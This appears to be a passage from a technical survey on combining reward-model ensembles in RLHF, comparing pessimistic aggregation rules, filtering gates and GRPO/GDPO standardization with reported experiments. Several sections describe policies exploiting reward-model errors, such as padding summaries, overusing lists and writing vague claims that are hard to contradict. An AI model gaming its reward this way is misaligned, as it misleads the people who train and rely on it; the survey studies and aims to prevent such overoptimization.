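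*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes risk-averse planning as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance, and lists planning for the worst case as one way to do this. The two criteria can conflict. If every candidate reward function gives gold a high value but they disagree about how high, a worst-case planner would collect the gold, while a planner that only minimized variance would not.

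For language models, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize unfamiliar responses directly. Their reward model converts each response into a list of numbers z that keeps mainly the information relevant to human preferences. They fit one normal distribution, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, to the responses of the starting policy. The penalty grows with the Mahalanobis distance,

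√((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)),

which is the number of standard deviations between a response and the mean, adjusted for correlations. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model's errors stood out as distant from the rest.

This is a mean-and-variance version of caution applied to the response's features instead of its scores. Distance doesn't distinguish an unusually good response from an unusually bad one. Using a single normal distribution could also make an unfamiliar response look familiar. If half the starting policy's responses lay at −3 on some feature and half at +3, a response at 0 would be unlike all of them but would have a distance of zero.

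### What a proof about the minimum covers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy shows that each policy π implies a reward,

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt,

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. An ensemble of policies therefore also gives each response several scores.

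*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one policy on each, and combines the policies by taking the minimum. PEPO puts the implied rewards on a common scale for each prompt, then favors responses to which all the policies give a reasonable probability.

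For example, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Without the correction for scale, the minimums for the three responses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the system mostly produces the second response, which neither policy ranked first. To sample from this distribution, the system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the probability that policy gave it. The system accepts half of the draws in this example, and it needs more attempts when the policies disagree more.

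The main theorem compares PEPO's policy with any other policy π*. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty is at most of order

√(C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, |X| is the number of prompts and |A| is the number of possible responses. C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* gives. If π* always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, C is 10. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the policy that the data cover worst, so one response with a share of 0.1% would raise the coefficient to at least 1,000. The minimum removes this dependence because, with enough members, PEPO is unlikely to overrate a response that the data barely cover.

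The proof applies to a setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, in which nothing learned about one carries over to another. The required ensemble size is 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ), where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of responses per prompt, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 100 prompts with ten responses each and δ = 5%, the ensemble needs 43 members. Real text has so many possible responses that the bound gives no useful number.

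Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble that is still pessimistic, because each additional member leaves less data for the others. Two or three members were enough in their experiments, and larger ensembles did worse with two of the models. PEPO's policy beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. The better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

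The theorem also assumes that all comparisons come from a single true reward function with random noise. It supports using the minimum to protect against errors from limited data, but it does not address ensemble members that represent people with different preferences.

### The minimum as a veto for a group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a worst-case rule for fairness among raters. The method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the policy to maximize the average reward of the group that does worst, minus the usual KL penalty. The paper justifies this with the egalitarian principle from social choice theory, which gives priority to the worst-off.

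They also prove that when a single reward model merges everyone's preferences, a group loses at least a constant times ε(1 − η) compared with a policy trained for that group alone, where η is the group's share and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. In one experiment, most simulated raters preferred positive movie reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The policy trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise traces the neglect of minorities to averaging in the learning objective, and argues for preserving differences in preferences while the reward models are learning.

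MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores over the policy's responses before taking the minimum, rather than taking the lowest score for each response. Suppose one group scores response P at 3 and Q at −1, the other scores P at −1 and Q at 3, and both score R at 0.5. Taking the lowest score for each response favors R. But a policy that gives P half the time and Q half the time gives both groups an average of 1, so the MaxMin objective would prefer that mixture to R if the KL penalty were the same.

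*MPO* (2025) connects the MaxMin objective to weighted sums of rewards. If an adversary chooses the groups' weights to make the weighted sum as low as possible, the result is the MaxMin objective. These weights represent priority for particular groups of people, whereas the similar adversary in the entropic score chooses weights that represent distrust of particular reward models.

Because of this difference, a developer should build the ensemble so that adding a second reward model for the same group doesn't give that group another chance to veto a response.

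If an ensemble has several members for each group, the developer could average the members within each group to reduce errors, then take the minimum of the group averages. With two groups of five members, equal true scores and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the combined score is on average 0.25 below the true score, compared with 1.54 below when the developer takes the minimum of all ten members.

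A worst-case rule over groups relies on the accuracy of each group's reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that when a minority supplies few comparisons, its reward model can be inaccurate, and the MaxMin objective may then depend on the least reliable model. The paper proposes using all the groups' data to learn the traits they share. The groups' scores also have to be comparable, which comparison data alone can't guarantee. Otherwise, a group could control the policy because its model happens to give low scores, even if the group isn't worse off.

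### Declining to decide

When the scores don't clearly favor one response, a system may be able to leave the decision to a person. Wang, He and colleagues tested this with sampled scores from their diffusion reward model. When choosing among several responses, they measured uncertainty as the chance that a sampled score for the runner-up exceeds one for the winner. For pairs, they used 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the chance that one response outscores the other. They then dropped the least certain decisions.

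| RMB test | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy on the most certain 70% | Implied accuracy on the other 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, best of several | 65.67% | 72.15% | 51% |
| Harmlessness, best of several | 61.24% | 68.23% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% | 64% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% | 63% |

Accuracy rose by 4.56 to 7.31 points. On five sets of questions with checkable answers, it rose by an average of 2.81 points. When the system had to decide every case, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 points.

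These gains are not directly comparable, because declining to decide leaves 30% of the cases to a person or a slower check. The last column shows how accurate that person or check would have to be on those cases for overall accuracy to improve. It is calculated from the other two columns, assuming every case counts equally. On helpfulness pairs, a reviewer who was right 80% of the time would raise overall accuracy from 80.8% to about 85.7%.

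Barla and colleagues suggest a similar use for PEPO but leave it for future work. If the system cannot find a response that its policies agree on within a set number of attempts, it could answer "I do not know".

The measure of uncertainty determines which cases reach a person. Suppose the system ranks responses by their mean and D is the runner-up. Two of the ten members score D above A, and eight score D above B. Wang, He and colleagues' measure would therefore be 20% when A wins and 80% when B wins, so the system would refer B to a person long before A, which is the wrong order if A contains the dangerous error. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give 45% in both cases. Neither version gives A's two scores of −4 extra weight for being so low. A developer worried about rare hazards could instead refer any response that at least two members score far below the fallback,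 though people would then have to review more responses.

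## What happened when policies were trained or selected on these scores?

A rule that works well for choosing among fixed responses can still fail in training, because training changes which responses the policy produces. The main experiments that compare aggregation rules in training or selection date from 2023 and 2024, and most used models far smaller than current ones. They give good evidence that an ensemble beats a single reward model, but the differences between rules were smaller and less consistent.

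### Five reward models and a simulated rater

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained an ensemble of five reward models on those labels. Each member had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to reflect how often human raters disagree.

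The experiments compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty under both best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

In best-of-n, all three rules gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75% ("up to 70%" in the paper's abstract). These figures measure the benefit of using an ensemble, whichever rule combines its scores. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. Even so, the three rules finished close together when the ensemble members had 44 million parameters. The responses these ensembles selected beat those selected by single reward models 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under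 the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty.

Results differed more between the rules under PPO. The table gives win rates against single reward models, measured with the gold reward model, for noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.5.

| Members | Optimizer | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
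| 7 million parameters | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

When the ensemble was made of the smallest reward models, a policy trained on their mean score was hardly better than one trained on a single reward model. Policies trained with the two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, did clearly better and were about level with each other. The one trained on the minimum reached 57.9%.

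Under PPO, neither pessimistic rule fully prevented overoptimization on its own, but either rule combined with a KL penalty of 0.01 did, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the resulting policy was much worse. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensemble policies with the small penalty stayed close to their best gold reward.

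They also tracked the variance of the members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy was trained on the mean score, but it rose by only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. So the policy trained on the mean drifted toward responses that the members disagreed about, as Coste and colleagues had feared.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model added little. Most reasonable values of λ, the strength of the penalty, worked well, so moderate differences in the penalty's shape may not matter much either, at least with these models.

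When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model wrote over and over in its sample response that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub for airlines. The policies trained on the minimum and the variance penalty gave readable answers, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles from downtown. A policy this small may not have learned the distance, and training on the members' scores evidently did not correct the error.

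### Members with separate pretraining

The ensemble members in these experiments all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether separate pretraining makes an ensemble more useful. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from the reward models described earlier. In one, the members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In the other, they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

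Members with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than members with the same pretraining seed. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter member chose the best of 64 summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Members with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and members with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Members with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the overrating, using the scores from members with different pretraining as the baseline. They also chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for members with different pretraining.

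Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the ensemble members on human preferences, using one dataset of Reddit post summaries and another of helpful dialogue replies. They combined the members' scores using the mean, the mean minus one standard deviation, the median or the minimum, and judged the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL. The table shows how often the response selected by best-of-n beat one from the starting policy. The members had 3 billion parameters, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

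| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

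The mean did best in all four ensemble settings. Pretraining the members separately raised the win rate with the mean by 2.7 points on summaries and 1.1 points on dialogue. With these more diverse members, using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the win rate by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 points on dialogue. So the choice of members mattered more than the choice of combining rule on summaries, but less on dialogue.

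Pessimistic scoring did slightly better than the mean with the smallest members, at 220 million parameters. On summaries, with separate pretraining, the mean reached 72.1%, the minimum 72.7% and the mean minus one standard deviation 73.1%. This fits Coste and colleagues' results, where the variance penalty helped the smallest members most in best-of-n. Small reward models probably make more errors that the other members don't share, so a penalty on disagreement has more errors to correct.

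Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using several KL penalties. The next table shows the average T5-XXL reward of policies trained with the lowest KL penalty they tried for each member size. All the ensembles in the table have separately pretrained members.

| Task and member size | KL penalty | One reward model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
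| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | −0.96 | −0.87 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.61 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 | 1.17 |

With the two larger sizes of reward model, the three rules scored within 0.1 of one another, and the ensembles beat a single reward model by about 0.4 to 0.9. The rules differed widely only in the last row, where subtracting the standard deviation nearly halved the reward. But when the members in that setting shared their pretraining, the mean minus one standard deviation did better, scoring 0.24 against 0.04 for the mean. These results don't consistently favor either rule.

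The smallest ensembles also overoptimized. On dialogue, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the T5-XXL reward from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean, and from 1.70 to 0.64 under the mean minus one standard deviation. When the members were larger and separately pretrained, the T5-XXL reward showed no such decline. However, T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the members and could share their errors. Evaluation by a large language model that had not been trained on that data showed more overoptimization.

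Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues, and several differences could explain this. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at every KL penalty, giving it more opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. The source of the labels could matter too. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of text, whereas human raters can have a consistent mild preference that every ensemble member learns to exaggerate.

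### Habits that the ensemble did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues looked at how the policies' writing changed during training. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained a list. After training on the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models, the policy used lists in about half of its responses. In the summary data, the preferred texts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the policy's summaries doubled in length during training. The longest passage it copied from the original post also doubled in length.

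On a third task, the members scored whether a news article supported a summary. Policies trained on these scores wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, apparently because a vague statement is harder to contradict. All the members rewarded this simple strategy. Using an ensemble improved the results only slightly, and pretraining the members separately made little difference.

If every member gives such a response a high score, an aggregation rule has no disagreement to use. But the evidence that all members agree is weaker for lists than for the other habits. Policies trained on single members reached the 50% level for three of the five members, so the other two may have rewarded lists less strongly. Eisenstein and colleagues tested these habits with the mean, so a rule that gives more weight to low scores might have limited the lists. It might also have had no effect, because a member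 can score lists highly even if a policy trained on it doesn't learn to produce them.

### Mixing the lowest score with the most confident one

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used a larger policy and a rule that depends directly on the lowest score. Their ensemble has five scoring heads on one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each head learns from a different fifth of the training data and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every response. Its score is a random draw from the normal distribution with those two values. The combined score is

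w · (score of the most confident head) + (1 − w) · (lowest score from any head),

where the most confident head is the one with the smallest standard deviation for that response, and w lies between 0 and 1.

This rule can separate A from B because their lowest scores differ, but the result depends heavily on which head is most confident. With w = 0.6, response A would score −0.4 if the most confident head were one of the eight that gave +2, and −4 if it were one of the two that gave −4.

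Yan and colleagues argue that the standard deviation measures confidence because it shrinks during training. Their loss makes this doubtful. If a head predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the target is t, the average squared error of its random draws is

(m − t)² + s².

The best value of s is therefore zero for every response, however wrong m is. A small s may mean that training covered similar responses well, but it doesn't show that the head is accurate.

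They trained policies with PPO for 800 steps at six values of w. They tested the policies on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills instead of using a gold reward model. The table shows the policies' average results over the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The starting model averaged 62.8%.

| w | Average accuracy after 800 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest score only) | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 64.0% |
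| 0.4 | 64.1% |
| 0.6 | 63.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.7% |
| 1 (most confident head only) | 63.0% |

The paper reports gains of 2.42% at w = 0.4 and 2.03% at w = 0.6 over the most confident head alone, although its introduction claims about 4%. The two smaller figures are averages of changes expressed as percentages of the starting model's accuracy. In percentage points, the gains are 1.06 and 0.89, and nearly a third of the 1.06-point gain comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Using the lowest score alone did almost as well as the best mixture, so the benefit seems to come from the lowest score, and the most confident head adds little.

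In another experiment, training on the minimum beat training on the maximum on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and tied on one. The mean fell between the two, and accuracy under it tended to decline after 800 steps. The mixture with w = 0.6 beat the mean on most benchmarks where training had a clear effect. These results are evidence for pessimism with an 8-billion-parameter policy, but they are limited evidence about real quality because multiple-choice questions and math problems don't measure whether people prefer the policy's responses.

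Yan and colleagues say the minimum has an advantage because a score that is too low does less harm than one that is too high. This explanation cannot hold when the scores of all responses to a prompt shift equally, because such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged. The minimum helps only if it lowers the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

Their other argument concerns useless reward models. They trained policies for 200 steps on random scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The policy deteriorated most with one random score per response, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant score. They attribute the minimum's advantage over a single score to its narrower range, which makes it more like a constant. But averaging narrows the range further. The standard deviation is 0.67 for the minimum of five such scores and 0.45 for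 their mean, so by this argument the policy should deteriorate less with the mean than with the minimum.

### Removing the disagreement, or dividing by it

Eisenstein and colleagues mention WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) as one way to avoid running every ensemble member on every response. WARM averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network, so there are no separate scores to compare. That network could give any score to a response like A or one like B, and later steps couldn't detect whether the original models disagreed.

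Banerjee and colleagues developed a variance-aware training method in 2024 and 2025 that keeps the disagreement and divides by its variance. In their simulations, described earlier, this worked better than subtracting the variance, but the simulations used only normally distributed errors, so they don't show how the method handles clusters.

### Training on a diffusion reward model

The diffusion reward model from 2026 can represent several peaks, so its policy experiment looks like a direct test of whether clusters matter. Wang, He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with PPO on 62,880 prompts, using three reward models. ArmoRM was trained on the same ratings as the diffusion model, and the diffusion model is built on the frozen language model from FsfairX. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies on two chat benchmarks.

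| Policy | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Trained on ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Trained on FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained on the diffusion model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model gave the best policy on both benchmarks, though by small margins. On MT-Bench it led FsfairX by 1.2 points, whereas PPO with FsfairX improved on the starting model by 14.2 points. The Arena-Hard scores are all near the bottom of a 100-point scale. Wang, He and colleagues report no variation between training runs for these results, so it is hard to know how much of the lead would remain after retraining.

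PPO received only the average of the sampled scores, so any benefit in this experiment must come from a more accurate average.

Averaging 32 samples per response, instead of using one, raised the diffusion model's accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 56.5% to 65.6%. In this benchmark, a reward model picks the best of several responses. The samples come from one trained model, so averaging them reduces sampling noise but not errors in what the model learned.

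In best-of-n, Wang, He and colleagues got a small gain from subtracting 0.4 standard deviations, and its size varied with the number of candidates. On questions with checkable answers, the gain was 0.06 points with two candidates, 0.18 with 16 and 0.16 with 32. The increase from two to 16 candidates fits the idea that selecting from more candidates turns up more overrated responses.

### Separating the shape of a penalty from its strength

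None of these experiments isolates the effect of responding to clusters. When the minimum does better or worse than a variance penalty, the reason could be that it responds to the position of the lowest score, or that it penalizes disagreement more heavily or lightly overall.

Taking the minimum and subtracting a variance penalty can lower a score by very different amounts. Suppose five members' scores for a response follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. The minimum is on average 1.16s below the mean. The variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used with λ = 0.5 averages 0.4s², because the variance among five members, calculated by dividing by five, averages 80% of the true variance. At s = 1, the minimum therefore lowers the score almost three times as much. The two reductions are equal at about s = 2.9, and above that the variance penalty lowers the score more.

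Eisenstein and colleagues' rules are closer in strength. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score by 0.84s to 0.94s, depending on whether the standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of five or four. Taking the minimum still lowers it by 24% to 38% more. This could explain why the minimum usually did slightly worse in best-of-n with the larger members, where pessimism did not help.

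Qiao and colleagues' 2026 best-of-16 test has the same limitation. It compared shifting weight toward low scores with a plain average, which applies no pessimism, so it can't show whether a variance penalty of similar strength would have produced as large a gain.

A fair comparison would use one ensemble, put its scores on a common scale for each prompt, and merge them once with the variance penalty and once with the entropic score, setting λ = 1/(2β). The two rules can still differ in strength when the scores aren't normally distributed, so the developer should also check how much each lowers the scores of typical responses on average, and adjust λ until the reductions match.

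A useful control would be to reflect the scores, replacing each member's score rᵢ with 2μ − rᵢ, where μ is the members' mean score for that response. This leaves the mean and the variance unchanged but moves a low minority to the same distance above the mean. Applied to A, it turns eight scores of +2 and two of −4 into eight of −0.4 and two of +5.6, which are exactly B's scores. Reflection would change an entropic score but not a variance-penalized one. If policies trained on the entropic score did better with the real scores than with the reflected ones, at matched strength, the position of the clusters would have carried useful information.

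Such a test could easily miss a real effect, because the rules choose the same response to most prompts if the ensemble members disagree about few responses. Suppose the variance penalty and the entropic score chose different responses on 5% of prompts, and the entropic score's choice was better in 60% of those cases. Its overall win rate would be only 50.5%, counting ties as half. A test with 1,000 prompts would include about 50 such cases, too few to distinguish 60% from an even split with confidence. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 2,000 prompts. For best-of-n, the experimenter can save effort by sending a judge only the prompts on which the rules disagree. This doesn't work for PPO, because each rule produces a different policy. The experimenter would have to train several policies per rule to separate the rule's effect from the variation between runs.

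## What happens when the single score acts as a gate?

Training pipelines often use the merged score as a gate, a step that determines whether a response is kept, chosen over others, scored with a different reward or reinforced. Gates can magnify a small difference between aggregation rules, because a slight change in score can move a response across the threshold for entering the training data. Some gates also cancel a penalty that the developer added on purpose.

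### Filtering by a threshold

The simplest gate filters data. The developer samples responses, merges the ensemble's scores for each one, and fine-tunes the policy on the responses that score above a threshold. In the ten-member example, the reference answer scores zero, so zero is a natural threshold.

| Condition for keeping a response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean above 0 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
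| Mean minus half the variance above 0 | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Median above 0 | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| At least 70% of members above 0 | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| No member below −1 | Drop | Keep | Drop | Keep |

All five conditions keep D. The 70% vote keeps A but not B because A has more supporters, and the veto does the reverse because B has no strong opponents.

A threshold that suits one rule is usually wrong for another. A developer who set the threshold at zero for the mean and then switched to the variance penalty would lose three of the four responses, and would have to lower the threshold below −2.08 to get them back. Keeping a fixed share of responses, such as the top quarter, holds the amount of data constant when the rule changes, but the quality of that data can still change.

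*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of moving a single reward model's threshold. It used 750 answers to 250 math problems whose solutions are hard to check automatically. The last row shows the best of the rule-based programs it tested, which compare an answer with the known solution.

| Gate | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are correct |
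|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |
| Rule-based program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 7 discarded another 29% of the correct answers but only modestly reduced the share of wrong answers among those that remained, which was still more than a fifth.

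### Choosing the best response or a clear pair

Best-of-n is a relative gate, because a response passes by scoring higher than the other candidates. Meta used it for training in *Llama 2* (2023), a report on an earlier family of language models. For each prompt, Meta sampled several answers, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it, which the report calls rejection sampling fine-tuning. Early versions of the chat model used only this method, and later ones added PPO.

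At first, each version learned only from samples from the previous version, and some abilities declined. For example, the third version had more trouble writing rhyming lines. The developers then included the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say helped considerably, though they give no figures.

A relative gate always lets one response through, even when every candidate is bad. It also needs a way to break ties. Under the mean, A, B and C tie for first place, so the choice may depend only on the order in which the program lists them.

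Some pipelines instead build preference pairs for methods such as DPO. They score several responses and keep a pair only if the gap between the two scores exceeds a minimum margin. With a margin of 0.5, the rules produce very different datasets from the same four responses:

| Rule | Pairs kept, out of six | Order of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 3 | D, then A, B and C tied |
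| Median | 5 | A, C, D, B |
| Entropic score, β = 1 | 6 | D, B, C, A |

The entropic score reverses four of the five pairs from the median, all except "D is better than B." A developer who changed the rule without checking the pairs could train the policy in nearly the opposite direction.

The result also depends on whether the developer merges the members' scores before or after subtracting one response's score from the other's. Suppose the developer uses the minimum to compare D with A. Merging first gives 0.5 for D and −4 for A, so D scores 4.5 points higher. Subtracting first gives one gap per member. Eight members score D 1.5 points below A, and two score it 4.5 points above. The lowest gap is negative whichever response is subtracted from the other, so the pair fails the margin in both directions. Subtracting first also cancels each member's offset for the prompt.

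### Standardizing scores within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write its central formula as

advantage of response j = (rⱼ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The group's average therefore works as a threshold, and a good response can receive a negative update if the others score higher. Treating the four responses as one group gives these advantages:

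| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Median | +1.49 | −1.31 | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| Entropic score, β = 1 | −1.53 | +0.53 | −0.15 | +1.16 |

When the score is the ensemble mean, D gets a large negative update even though every member scores it above the reference and it trails the others by only 0.3 points. Adding the variance penalty reverses the sign of every update. The gap is now 2.58 points, but the updates are exactly the same size as before because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

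This leaves the developer little control over the strength of the penalty. Any λ above about 0.052 gives the second row of the table, and any smaller λ gives the first, so raising λ from 0.05 to 0.06 reverses all four updates. Raising it from 0.1 to 10 changes nothing in this group. The change would be more gradual in a group with more varied scores.

### Penalties that cancel

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a penalty that lowers every score in a group equally doesn't change the advantages. For example, if a prompt is so unusual that the reward models disagree strongly about every response to it, a variance penalty might take 2 points off each response without affecting the GRPO update. But the same penalty could make all the responses fail a fixed threshold.

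Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, prove a general version of this result for their own method, which standardizes scores similarly. Adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as a protection against reward hacking, because the policy isn't rewarded for a stock phrase that raises every response's score equally. But the same property also cancels any caution applied by lowering or shrinking all of a prompt's scores in this way. A developer who wants the policy to learn less from a prompt has to act after standardization, for example by shrinking the advantages.

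Tao and colleagues give more weight to prompts on which one reward model's scores vary widely across responses, with weights from 0.5 to 2. Their formula multiplies every reward for a prompt by its weight, but ordinary GRPO would cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation, which is easy to miss. Yet they report that weighting raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on harder ones. If the weights caused these gains, the training code presumably applied them to the advantages or did not divide by the standard deviation.

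### Standardizing each reward before adding

When a pipeline adds several rewards and then standardizes the total, different combinations of rewards can produce the same update. Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the second response earns both rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write image captions, proves that the same loss of information occurs with continuous rewards.

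The GDPO method standardizes each reward within the group, then adds the results. The response that earns both rewards then gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. Finally, GDPO rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

This avoids two faults of the shared standard deviation that *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes. The reward with the largest scale can dominate it, and rewards that move in opposite directions can shrink it until small differences become large advantages. The second fault appears in the example, where the members disagree by several points about A, B and C, but their disagreements cancel in the mean. The group's standard deviation therefore falls to 0.13, so D's small deficit becomes an advantage of −1.73.

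A developer could apply the same method to an ensemble by standardizing each member's scores within the group. This would remove each member's offset for the prompt, because the offset is part of the average that gets subtracted. If every row of the original table lists the members in the same order, averaging their standardized scores gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardized scores | +0.44 | −0.44 | +0.19 | −0.19 |

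Standardizing each member's scores separately breaks the tie between A, B and C, but it puts A first. The two members that give A low scores also have the widest range of scores, so standardizing shrinks the penalty they apply to A. This method preserves more information about which members disagree, but less about how strongly they disagree.

Disagreement among the members also makes the update smaller. The four values have a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 1 if the members had agreed. GDPO's final step divides the values for all prompts in the batch by the same number, so a prompt on which the members disagree would keep its smaller update. Ordinary GRPO cancels this form of caution about whole prompts.

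Separate standardization gives a member whose scores differ by only hundredths of a point as much influence on the group as one whose scores differ by several points, even if the small differences are noise. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the scores are almost identical.

GDPO also doesn't separate every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues consider three responses, two that earn only the first reward and one that earns only the second. With equal weights, all three get an advantage of zero, because the standardized scores for the two rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages, but only the standardized scores for each reward are nonzero, not their sum.

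Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardize (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add, then subtract the average only | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Standardize separately, then add (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

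When the division by the standard deviation was dropped instead, the policy in this experiment never learned the format. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME, a set of competition math problems, before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO therefore mainly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers much shorter. When three rewards were used to train code writing, programs from the two methods passed similar shares of tests, though GDPO's had slightly fewer bugs.

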